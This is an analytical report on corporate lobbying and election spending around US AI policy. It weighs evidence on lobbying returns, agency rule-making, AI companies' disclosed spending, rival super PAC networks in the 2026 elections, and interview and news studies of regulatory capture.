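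The coal industry's figures show how both results can be true. Its coalition of mining companies and coal-burning utilities spent an average of $291,588 on each policy it lobbied on, and the average policy was worth $802 million to it. Lobbying would therefore break even if it raised the coalition's chance of success by 0.036 percentage points, or about one chance in 2,750. An increase of 0.054 points would be worth $433,000, a profit of nearly 50%. Kang's estimate of coal's return is higher, at 146%. One reason is that the 0.054-point figure is the net effect of lobbying by all sides, while the return compares a coalition's prospects with what they would be if it stayed out and its rivals adjusted.

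An effect of this size would change about five outcomes in 10,000 policies, so a study of winners and losers on 98 issues could not detect it. Baumgartner and colleagues' weak correlations are therefore not evidence that companies waste their lobbying money. A high return on lobbying also does not show that lobbyists usually get the policies they want.

Kang's estimates depend heavily on a model. Disclosure reports give each organisation's total spending but not how much went on each policy, so Kang assumed that companies spend until another dollar would no longer pay for itself. If companies lobby out of habit or fear instead, the returns could be much lower. The model's estimate of $770 million for policies directly relevant to the renewables coalition is reassuringly close to the $736 million average value of policies that authorised direct government spending, most of them for renewable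 energy. But the confidence interval for the value of a coal policy is wide, running from $195 million to $5.3 billion.

The model also implies that the first dollars matter most. Under the most favourable conditions, an opponent who spends $1,000 reduces a policy's chances by 0.12 points, while one who spends $3 million reduces them by only 1.2 points, an estimate that is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Spending $3 million in support adds just 0.05 points. Kang warns that this advantage for opponents may disappear under a different version of the model, but it fits what Baumgartner and colleagues found about existing policy. It also has some support from a study of the climate bill that Congress considered in 2009. According to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*, firms that expected to lose from the bill lobbied significantly more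 effectively than those that expected to gain.

These estimates do not show that a ban on lobbying would have little effect, because they cover only policies that are already in a bill. Kang notes that companies may exert much of their influence earlier, by shaping what Congress considers at all. The estimates also measure influence and private profit rather than capture, since some of the policies may have been good for the public.

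### Business influence on agency rules

The evidence of business influence is somewhat stronger for agencies than for Congress, which more people watch. Yackee and Yackee studied almost 1,700 public comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001. Business commenters influenced the final rules, while other commenters did not, and business had more influence when it supplied a larger share of the comments. Earlier studies had found little sign of bias toward business.

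A similar pattern appears at a later stage, when the White House budget office reviews draft rules. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) examined more than 1,500 of these reviews. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups had lobbied, but not when only public interest groups had. This is an association, and businesses may choose to lobby on the rules that are easiest to change. Research on public campaigns has the same problem. *Policy Influence*, a study of pressure on US agencies, suggests that groups may decide whether to mobilise the public based on how likely they think they are to win. It also found that coalitions did better when more members of Congress supported them, and that legislators sided disproportionately with business-led coalitions.

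Love's study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 is less alarming. According to Tran and colleagues' summary, about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love attributes this to agencies building a record that would stand up in court while keeping their freedom to decide. A citation is therefore poor evidence that a company got what it wanted.

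The two-thirds figure doesn't show that comments were useless, because some commenters want an agency to keep its draft and succeed when nothing changes. Companies may also have influenced the draft. Susan Webb Yackee, in *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, points out that research on comments often ignores private conversations before a proposal appears, when lobbyists can shape the text or stop the agency from proposing anything.

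Companies may also influence rules by giving regulators useful information. In a survey of 115 former US Environmental Protection Agency regulators, which Tran and colleagues cite, respondents said they valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. Companies often have the best data, so some of their influence may improve the rules.

Officials can discount a company's advice if they know where it comes from, but corporate donations can hide the source. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand and colleagues found that nonprofits' comments resemble those of their corporate donors. An agency that receives similar comments from a company and a nonprofit may take them for two independent opinions. The resemblance alone doesn't prove that the money changed what the nonprofit wrote, since companies presumably prefer to fund nonprofits that already agree with them. But even a nonprofit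 that sincerely agrees might not have had the staff to comment without the donation, in which case the agency would still hear more from the company's side.

### Which findings should apply to AI

Defenders of existing policy should have an advantage in AI too, but the companies aren't always the ones defending it. The US has no comprehensive federal law on frontier AI, so a developer that opposes one only has to block each bill at some stage. But if a developer wants federal preemption of state laws, it needs Congress to act, which gives the advantage to those defending the state laws.

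Kang's arithmetic also applies to AI companies, because it requires only a large stake. If preemption were worth $5 billion to a developer, a $10 million campaign would pay for itself by raising the chance of passage by 0.2 percentage points. Nobody could detect a change that small from the outcomes of a few bills. Kang's estimate of 0.054 points, however, may not hold for AI. Kang cautions against applying it to other subjects, and an official who depends on a handful of companies for technical knowledge may find their objections harder to dismiss than those of one energy firm among hundreds.

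Donations probably buy less access for the largest AI companies than they did for CREDO's members, although Kalla and Broockman expected a larger effect for wealthy groups. The chief executive of OpenAI can see a senator without donating to anyone. The result seems more relevant to smaller developers and campaign groups, which might otherwise meet only junior staff.

Public attention probably limits what money can do in the most visible fights. Like the dispute over trade with China, a national AI bill has well-connected people on both sides. Many AI decisions are much more obscure. One of the 98 issues that Baumgartner and colleagues studied was how much a public health programme should pay social workers in nursing facilities. The choice of a test threshold in a technical standard could attract about as little notice, and a company might face no organised opponent.

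The research on agency rules is harder to apply to AI, because the United States has no single AI regulator. AI companies lobby Congress, the White House, several agencies and the states, and a company that loses in one place can try another. If Congress passed one of the bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, frontier developers could lobby one agency on every detail of its testing rules, and the studies of business comments would be much more relevant.

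## What AI companies spend on lobbying and elections

US law requires AI companies to disclose part of their political spending, mainly in quarterly lobbying reports and election committee filings. Some of the most useful political work does not appear in these records.

### What a lobbying disclosure contains

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires organisations that employ lobbyists to report to Congress every quarter. They report their total spending on federal lobbying, the names of their lobbyists, and the chambers and agencies those lobbyists contacted. They also select broad subject codes, such as "taxes" or "defense", and describe the specific issues in a free-text field, often by listing bills. Outside lobbying firms file a separate report for each client and state their fees.

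Companies don't have to say on the lobbying disclosure form which side of a bill they took, which officials their lobbyists met, or how much they spent on each subject. So nobody can look up what Meta spends on AI policy. In the second quarter of 2026, its lobbyists worked on online child safety, privacy, AI transparency and energy infrastructure, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), and Meta reported one combined total of $5.99 million.

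Public relations and advertising don't count as lobbying. Staff who spend less than a fifth of their time lobbying don't have to register, so most of their work isn't counted either. A policy director can plan a campaign against a bill, or a chief executive can have dinner with a senator, without being named in any filing. State lobbying is recorded in separate state registers, which is a large gap for AI because states have passed most of the laws that frontier developers object to. A source in Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts* described companies as "playing Whac-a-Mole at the state level" while they lobby in Washington.

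Some federal work is also missing from lobbying data. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O’Grady, 2026), a report for the campaign group Public Citizen, gives the example of Rich Glick, a former chairman of the federal energy regulator who now runs a consulting firm. The firm represents a data-centre trade group, whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, in the rule-making discussions of PJM, which runs the wholesale power market for all or part of 13 states. These discussions affect how quickly and cheaply data centres get power.

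### The latest totals

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an investigation by the government watchdog POGO. That was 22% more than in the previous quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any Big Tech firm (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

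The $7.5 million may be too high. *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (24 Orë, 2026), an Albanian news report, gives nearly $6 million for the same companies and quarter. The second-quarter figures show a similar gap. POGO's growth rate implies a total of about $6.1 million, but *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reported $3.17 million for OpenAI and Anthropic together. About $2 million of that was Anthropic's, and Nvidia spent less than Anthropic, so the three can't have spent much more than $5 million. The higher totals could come from adding outside lobbying firms' reports to the companies' own, which would count the firms' fees twice because a company's own report should already include them.

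Anthropic and OpenAI have increased their lobbying spending, but from a low base. Anthropic spent $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, up from $360,000 a year earlier, and OpenAI spent $1 million, up from $560,000, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Over the first half of the year, Anthropic spent $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, much the same as in earlier years, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which summarises a Financial Times analysis. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Meta spent $26.29 million in 2025, more than any other company in any industry.

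Not all of the new spending is about AI safety law. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon during the first quarter over how the military could use its models in classified work, which gave it a reason to lobby apart from any AI legislation. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI-related bills in the current session of Congress.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, told POGO that the companies are spending so much because the public is demanding regulation. The contest model described earlier would also predict this, since a company spends least when nobody opposes it. On that reading, the rise in lobbying since 2024 is a sign that AI companies feel more threatened, but it isn't evidence of whether they are getting their way.

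Estimates of what all industries spend on AI lobbying are larger and rougher. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the fourth quarter, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Oprysko (2026), in *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*, reported more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36% from a year earlier. But that implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, which is more than the $37.2 million record. The two analyses must have used different counting methods, so their figures can't reliably be combined to show a trend.

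### Counting AI lobbyists

Tanglis and O'Grady counted the lobbyists working on AI and related issues. They searched five years of House lobbying reports for mentions of artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles, data centres and related terms such as "large language model". They found that 3,570 lobbyists, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, reported work on at least one of these subjects in 2025, up from 1,332, or 11%, in 2022.

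One lobbyist may work for several clients, so Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. Businesses or their trade groups were the client in 82% of the 6,110 pairings in 2025, and unions, universities and advocacy groups were the client in the rest. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists (91), followed by Microsoft (63), Meta (55), the tax-software company Intuit (51) and Amazon (48). Andreessen Horowitz had 42, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was in the top 30.

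The count misses companies that write "energy infrastructure" when they mean data centres, because they don't match the search. It also overcounts heavily, because a lobbyist who mentions AI once in a year of work on hospital payments counts the same as one who works only on AI, and because most of the clients don't build frontier models. The top 30 include Walmart, Netflix and the American Hospital Association, which mainly use AI or worry about it and may well want legal duties to fall on developers. So although the 82% is good evidence that officials hear mostly from business, it is weak evidence that they hear mostly one view.

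*Generative Influence* says the surge in lobbyists has "effectively throttled federal regulation of AI", but the number of lobbyists can't show this. Congress had not regulated frontier AI in 2022 either, when there were little more than a third as many AI lobbyists.

### Two networks with opposite aims

AI companies and their investors have put far more money into the 2026 elections than into lobbying. By late September, they and their executives had given over $180 million to super PACs and allied nonprofits, according to *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a report by Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on political money. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. The two largest networks spent much of their money opposing each other, so the report is misleading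 when it treats the donors as a single industry buying the policies it prefers.

Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025, supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Its arm Think Big supports Democrats, and another, American Mission, supports Republicans. A linked nonprofit, Build American AI, runs advertisements on federal legislation and doesn't have to name its donors.

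Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the network announced in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. By July, federal filings showed only $75.8 million raised by its three super PACs, according to Citation Needed, a newsletter that tracks technology money in politics. The nonprofit's undisclosed income and donors' unpaid pledges could explain some of the gap. A super PAC that wants to frighten candidates also has a reason to announce the largest total it can defend.

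The filings also don't always show where the money went. In May, Campaign Legal Center complained to the Federal Election Commission that American Mission and Think Big had each sent more than 90% of their spending to two Delaware corporations. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026), both corporations registered on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses. If the complaint is right, the public can see how much the two committees spent on a race but not which firms made the advertisements.

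Public First started a few months after Leading the Future, to oppose it. It wants stronger safeguards and opposes federal efforts to override state AI laws without replacing them with adequate protections. Like its rival, it has separate super PACs for each party, plus a nonprofit, Public First Action. The nonprofit said in June that it had raised $80 million (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)).

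Anthropic, the best-known donor, announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action in February 2026, saying it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy. The gift is more than five times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in the first half of the year. Anthropic had given nothing more by the end of June, but *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) cites a July 22 Reuters report of a $20 million donation, which appears to be a second gift. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million.

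Sledge also reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. It isn't clear whether this condition covered the February gift. Even if it did, the nonprofit can spend more of its other donors' money on elections if Anthropic pays for its research and issue campaigns. The condition lets Anthropic say truthfully that it isn't paying for attacks on candidates, but it probably doesn't much reduce the number of attacks.

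Several smaller groups also spend on elections. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, funds a super PAC called You Can Push Back that supports AI regulation. Meta pays for its own committees in Texas and California. In June, Tech Oversight's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026) covered 17 committees that had together raised over $237 million, so any total for "AI money" depends heavily on which committees it includes.

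### The New York primary

The two networks opposed each other directly in New York's 12th Congressional District, which covers the middle of Manhattan. The incumbent, Jerry Nadler, was retiring, and the seat is safely Democratic, so the winner of the Democratic primary on June 23 was very likely to go to Congress. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman and former engineer at the data company Palantir, entered the race in October 2025. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's safety law for AI developers.

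Leading the Future made Bores its main target. An early advertisement warned that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules. By mid-February the network had spent $1.1 million against Bores, and Public First's Democratic arm had responded with an initial $450,000 in support of him (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026)). A March poll put Bores at 20%, one point ahead of Micah Lasher, a fellow assemblyman, and two ahead of Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reports that Public First Action supplied the poll. Because the group supported Bores, the one-point lead is almost no evidence that he was ahead.

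Most of the money came at the end of the primary. In early June, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* listed a total of $9.67 million. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that by June 17 Leading the Future had spent $7.6 million against Bores, and groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent more than $10 million supporting him. Leading the Future told the reporters that it supports AI regulation but thinks Congress should take the lead.

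Lasher won with 39% of the vote. Bores came second and Schlossberg third. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act. On election night, he told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

News reports put total spending on the race at between $21 million and $29 million, mostly because they include different groups. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) counts every super PAC that favoured safety rules. *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (WYSU, 2026), an NPR report, gives two totals, the lower of which covers only groups linked to Anthropic and OpenAI.

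| Count | Groups included | For Bores | Against Bores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, early June | AI super PACs | $5.5 million | $4.2 million | $9.7 million |
| Sledge | The two networks | | | $21.3 million |
| Stan | The two networks | about $15 million | $8.1 million | about $23 million |
| WYSU, lower total | Groups linked to OpenAI or Anthropic | | | over $23 million |
| Rogelberg | Leading the Future and all pro-safety super PACs | $19 million | $8 million | $27 million |
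| WYSU, higher total | All AI and technology groups | | | over $29 million |

Larsen's super PAC spent $3.3 million on Bores. Together with the two networks' $23 million, that makes about $26 million, which is close to Rogelberg's figure. Smaller groups probably account for most of the difference. Sledge's total for the same two networks is about $2 million lower than the others, perhaps because Sledge treats affiliated committees differently. In early June the two sides had spent fairly similar amounts, but in the later counts by Stan and Rogelberg, Bores's supporters had outspent the groups attacking him by about two to one.

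Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing Bores, who lost, but the attacks may not have caused his defeat. Lasher had been the favourite and had $10 million of help from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor for whom he once worked. Lasher also promised to pursue much the same AI policies as Bores, so Leading the Future did not get a representative with different views on AI. Public First and its allies spent twice as much supporting Bores and lost. Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, argued the day before the vote that Bores had gained support after coming under attack. That is plausible, since the advertisements made an obscure assemblyman nationally known. However, Bores's supporters were also paying to publicise him in the same weeks, and one election is not enough to separate the two effects.

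Leading the Future spent more on opposing Bores than OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026. By July it had reported spending $8 million against Democrats, nearly all of it against Bores, and nothing against Republicans.

### The November results

According to Stan, AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the whole election cycle. Much of the coverage combined this with money from the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PACs spent about $170 million. For example, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side the two industries backed had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the vote, with $74.7 million spent on losing sides. But about $64 million of that was crypto money in one Ohio Senate race, so the total mostly reflects crypto spending rather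 than AI spending.

AI groups had spent money in nine of the 12 races. The table lists their spending separately, using White's figures except where Stan gives a higher one.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, $4.1–4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost |
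| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | Hinson lost |
| Kansas Senate | AI groups, $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Marshall lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Marques lost in November |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary; Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against her in November | Buckhout lost |
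| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary | Ricketts won |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R); You Can Push Back, $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) in the primary | Rutinel beat Evans |

Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative group, and Guardrails Alliance describes itself as workers and activists who want stronger rules.

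Party predicts every result in the table except Nebraska's. AI groups supported eight Republicans, and seven lost, whether their backers wanted more regulation or less. The two candidates AI groups opposed in November were also Republicans, and both lost. Democrats won control of Congress that night, and a swing of that size could explain nearly all of these results even if AI money had no effect. The swing could equally have hidden an effect, since Graham might have lost by more without Leading the Future's help.

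South Carolina's Senate race is the only one where AI itself may have affected the result. The Democratic winner, Annie Andrews, called Graham "Data Center Darline", and on the same day voters across the country rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Leading the Future spent more here than on any other competitive seat, and the unpopularity of the AI industry, which funds the group, may have hurt its candidate. But Republicans also lost Senate seats in states where data centres were a smaller issue, and one race isn't enough to determine how much each cause contributed.

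November was a poor test anyway, because the AI networks mostly stayed out of close races. A few days before the vote, Sledge compared federal filings with independent race ratings and found that the two networks had put $50.7 million into primaries, more than two-fifths of it into the Bores race. Contested general elections had received only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. Campaign-finance experts told Sledge that the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become. If so, public hostility limited what the networks could do with their money even before the vote.

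### How safe seats inflate a win rate

Fairshake, the largest crypto network, was the model for Leading the Future, and its record shows that a high win rate can come mostly from safe races. A spokesman said that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) divides the races by how close forecasters had expected them to be. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite. In competitive races it won 10 out of 18, and about half of its $154.5 million was spent backing losers.

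A win rate includes safe races as well as competitive ones, so a super PAC can raise it by spending on more safe races. If Fairshake had spent a few thousand dollars on another 100 certain winners, its win rate by White's count would have risen from 91% to nearly 96%, but the extra spending would not have changed the result of any election.

Even 10 wins out of 18 is hard to interpret. If each race had been a coin toss and the money had no effect, Fairshake would still have won at least 10 about 41% of the time. But if each of its candidates had only a 40% chance before it started spending, it would have won about seven on average without the money's help, so 10 would look fairly good. A useful test would compare the results with forecasts made before the spending began. It would also need more races than the AI networks have entered and a way to account for a national swing.

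The groups' own assessments of the results don't help much. Public First called them "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", as Stan reports, but most of the Republicans it had supported in close races also lost. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. His statement is more interesting because OpenAI's president is one of Leading the Future's main funders, but it was also a convenient thing to say about an unpopular campaign just before an election.

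### What voters think about AI

Polls help explain why the spending brought so little visible benefit. In March 2026, an NBC News poll found that 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Gallup found that 70% of respondents opposed data centres in their own area, mostly because of environmental and quality-of-life concerns. *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026) cites another Gallup poll in which 97% favoured AI regulation in general.

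A 97% result mostly shows that the question was too easy. Leading the Future also says it supports regulation, so someone who gives the popular answer could agree with either network. The networks disagree over whether a federal law should override state laws, what developers must disclose, and who can stop a release. A general question about "regulating AI" doesn't measure opinion on any of these.

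Voters also care less about AI than the campaign coverage implied. When Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, AI ranked 29th, even though it had risen in importance more than any other issue. Peltzman's model implies that politicians respond to opposition that might lose them votes. A proposed data centre near voters' homes can provoke that kind of opposition, but a clause on model testing probably can't yet, so a company could lose badly on data centres and still get its way on the details of a safety bill.

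### Influence that no result reveals

A super PAC can affect policy without changing who wins an election. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who now runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the spending is partly a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future wants them to expect an attack if they push for AI rules without the industry's input, and Public First wants them to expect help if they push for rules. Bores also warned during the campaign that the attacks would deter other legislators.

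A state senator might quietly drop an AI bill after watching what happened to Bores, and no election result would show it. His defeat alone might deter someone who doesn't look closely at why he lost. There is some evidence against this kind of deterrence. On the night of the primary, Lasher promised to regulate AI, and the sponsors of the three frontier AI bills before Congress in December were evidently not deterred. But looking at sponsors leaves out any legislators who were deterred from sponsoring a bill.

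Spending in safe seats also makes more sense on this view. A donation to a candidate who is sure to win can't change the result, but the winner may remember it, and the CREDO experiment described earlier suggests that merely being called donors can get a group a meeting with more senior people. The new Congress doesn't sit until January 2027, so nobody can yet know whether the members the networks helped will vote differently on AI.

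If election spending deters legislators, the effect might be detectable in the bills they sponsor rather than in their votes. Researchers could compare how often legislators sponsored AI safety bills before and after Leading the Future appeared in August 2025, and check whether sponsorship fell more among those facing competitive primaries. If it did, that would be decent evidence of influence, though not by itself of capture.

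## What interviews, news reports, hearings and public comments show

Researchers have used interviews with policy experts, news stories, Senate testimony and public comments to government agencies to study what company representatives tell officials and how officials respond. Spending records do not show either. Each method picks up some kinds of influence and misses others, so the main channel in one study can barely appear in another.

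### Seventeen interviews

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. They found the experts through employers, published lists, web searches and referrals, and deliberately invited people with different ideologies. Two interviews were with congressional staffers, one current and one former, and five were with academics and other researchers. Six were with people at US think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four were with people at think tanks in the EU and the UK.

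The researchers did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI models. This kept out self-serving answers from the companies, but it also meant that no interviewee could say what a company had wanted from a particular meeting. Several interviewees worked for organisations that compete with companies for officials' attention, so they also had interests of their own.

After some general questions, the interviewer showed each expert a list of channels through which companies might influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. The list included direct channels, in which companies act on officials, and indirect ones, in which companies act on academics, journalists, auditors or the public, who then influence officials. The table gives some of the results.

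| Channel | What companies do | Interviews naming it, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, hold private meetings, host dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shape research through funding, computing power and jobs | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold information or release it selectively | 9 |
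| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for technical skill or fame | 7 |
| Media capture | Sponsor content, co-host events, cultivate journalists | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give campaign money or flattering invitations | 4 |
| Information overload | Send officials more than they can assess | 1 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delay or disrupt formal work, such as standard-setting | 1 |

The high counts may be partly due to the list, since people readily agree that a plausible channel matters once someone describes it to them. The low counts are harder to explain this way, because information overload was also on the list and interviewees passed over it in 16 interviews.

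Agenda-setting came first partly because it is a broad category. Interviewees said companies told officials that regulation would let China win an AI race, or that safety and innovation conflict. They also said companies directed attention towards some uses of AI and away from others. An AI ethics researcher said that the focus on generated text and images allows police, military and surveillance uses to be ignored.

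A company can also set the agenda by acting first. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of commitments about how it will handle more dangerous models, before any law required one, and several companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Interviewees worried that legislators would start from these documents. A good company policy can save a legislator months of work, but nobody might think to ask for something the company left out, such as a test by an outsider.

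The former congressional staffer added that companies like to fight in the "technical weeds", and compared debating them there to arguing with the military about its own statistics. An official who agrees to argue over technical details has to rely on the company's figures, and groups without engineers can't take part.

Agenda-setting is hard to distinguish from ordinary argument. A campaign group that warns senators about human extinction, for example, is also trying to change what they think about. The 15 out of 17 figure is good evidence that experts see companies working hard to frame the debate, but it doesn't show that companies frame it more successfully than anyone else.

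The next most common answer was advocacy, which is closer to what people usually mean by lobbying. Much of it is informal. One researcher said that officials more or less have to see lobbyists, because refusing looks like a snub. The current congressional staffer said that trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI. A trade association's position can look like an industry consensus even if its largest members decided it and others disagree. One expert called industry consensus "by far the biggest channel of influence". Wei and colleagues also cite press reports that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. If those reports are right, a company's public endorsements are a poor guide to what it asks officials for.

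Academic capture means that companies shape research and, through it, the advice that officials get. Universities can't afford the computing power that large models need, so researchers who study them often depend on a developer. The former staffer said that companies also don't have to change anyone's mind, because they can support people who already sincerely agree with them, for example with a professorship or a seat on an advisory board. One interviewee recalled asking a group of critics of corporate influence at an academic conference how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and said that a large share had.

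Companies manage information partly by withholding it. Interviewees pointed out that OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and that developers rarely reveal what is in their training data. Companies also publicise their most responsible uses of AI, which makes new rules seem less necessary. But officials can't simply ignore what companies tell them. The former staffer described a congressional hearing at which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked against cybercrime. Their testimony mixed real expertise with points that suited their employer.

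Most interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured. They mainly feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of them doubted that this was happening. One said that AI companies had not yet commercialised their products well enough to be thinking about protecting them. That reason is now out of date because the companies have large revenues to protect. The other said that regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. This is some evidence against applying Stigler's theory to frontier developers, although a rule could still burden smaller firms that build on their models.

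Nobody suggested that officials identified with the AI industry in the way Kwak describes among bank regulators. Enforcement came up less often than the content of rules, because no government in the study was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI.

The sample was small and not random, and the interviewer asked only about harmful influence. The counts show how many interviews mentioned a channel, not how much it changed any decision. The results are most useful as a guide to which channels to study.

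### Counting capture in the news

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, tried to count corporate influence in news coverage. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss reports about AI regulation. They used earlier research on industries such as tobacco and oil to sort their findings into 27 mechanisms.

| Category | Number of mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
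| Direct influence on policy | 4 | Lobbying, private meetings, political contributions |
| Conflicting involvement | 3 | Officials taking company jobs or owning company shares |
| Market influence | 4 | Setting standards in a consortium, getting small firms to oppose a rule |
| Elusion of law | 6 | Disregarding laws, retaliating against whistleblowers, bribery |
| Epistemic and discourse influence | 10 | Hype, playing down risks, governments repeating industry arguments |

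This taxonomy is a good checklist for investigators. It includes tactics that would not appear in lobbying disclosures, such as organising small businesses to speak against a rule that a large company opposes.

The researchers then applied it to 100 articles. They drew 25 at random from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters stories from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* says all 100 stories came from around those events, but in the paper that rule applies only to the Reuters stories.

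They found 249 instances of capture mechanisms, 79 in the hand-picked articles and 170 in the Reuters stories. Only 11 articles, all from Reuters, contained none.

Two annotators separately labelled the mechanisms in each article. At first they chose exactly the same labels for 21 articles, shared at least one for another 44, and had none in common for the remaining 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped any label that one of them still thought had too little evidence. For example, one annotator had labelled a partnership between the French developer Mistral and a German defence start-up as economic coercion of the German government. The team decided that coercion required an explicit threat and removed the label.

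Discussion is a reasonable way to settle labels that depend on interpretation, and it caught some plain mistakes. But colleagues agreed on the total of 249 this way, and another team could get a very different total from the same articles.

The two sets of articles also gave very different results. Lobbying appeared in ten of the 25 hand-picked articles (40%) and about two of the 75 Reuters stories (3%). The revolving door, meaning movement between government posts and the companies they oversee, appeared in 24% of the hand-picked articles and 5% of the Reuters stories. People interested in capture had chosen the articles in the forum, so it isn't surprising that many were about lobbying. Reuters mostly reports events, and routine meetings with lobbyists are seldom newsworthy. Neither percentage measures how common lobbying is. Large technology companies spent millions of dollars a year on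 it throughout the period, though few of the Reuters stories mentioned it.

How the team chose the Reuters stories probably affected the results too. Each headline had to contain at least one of 17 terms, including the names of eight technology companies, "Musk" and "antitrust". These terms favour stories about companies in legal trouble, which may partly explain why disregarding existing laws appeared in 17% of the articles and misinterpreting them in 14%, well ahead of lobbying in the Reuters sample.

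The definition of capture affects the count even more. Carpenter and Moss's test requires that the industry's actions moved policy away from the public interest. Birhane and colleagues' labels don't require any change in policy, so they also cover exaggerated product claims, conference sponsorship and breaches of copyright law. If a privacy regulator fines a developer for misusing personal data, an annotator could record that the company disregarded existing law, which would add one to the total, even though a captured regulator would have been less likely to impose the fine. An official who studies a rule and decides that it would discourage investment could get the same label as one who repeats a lobbyist's briefing.

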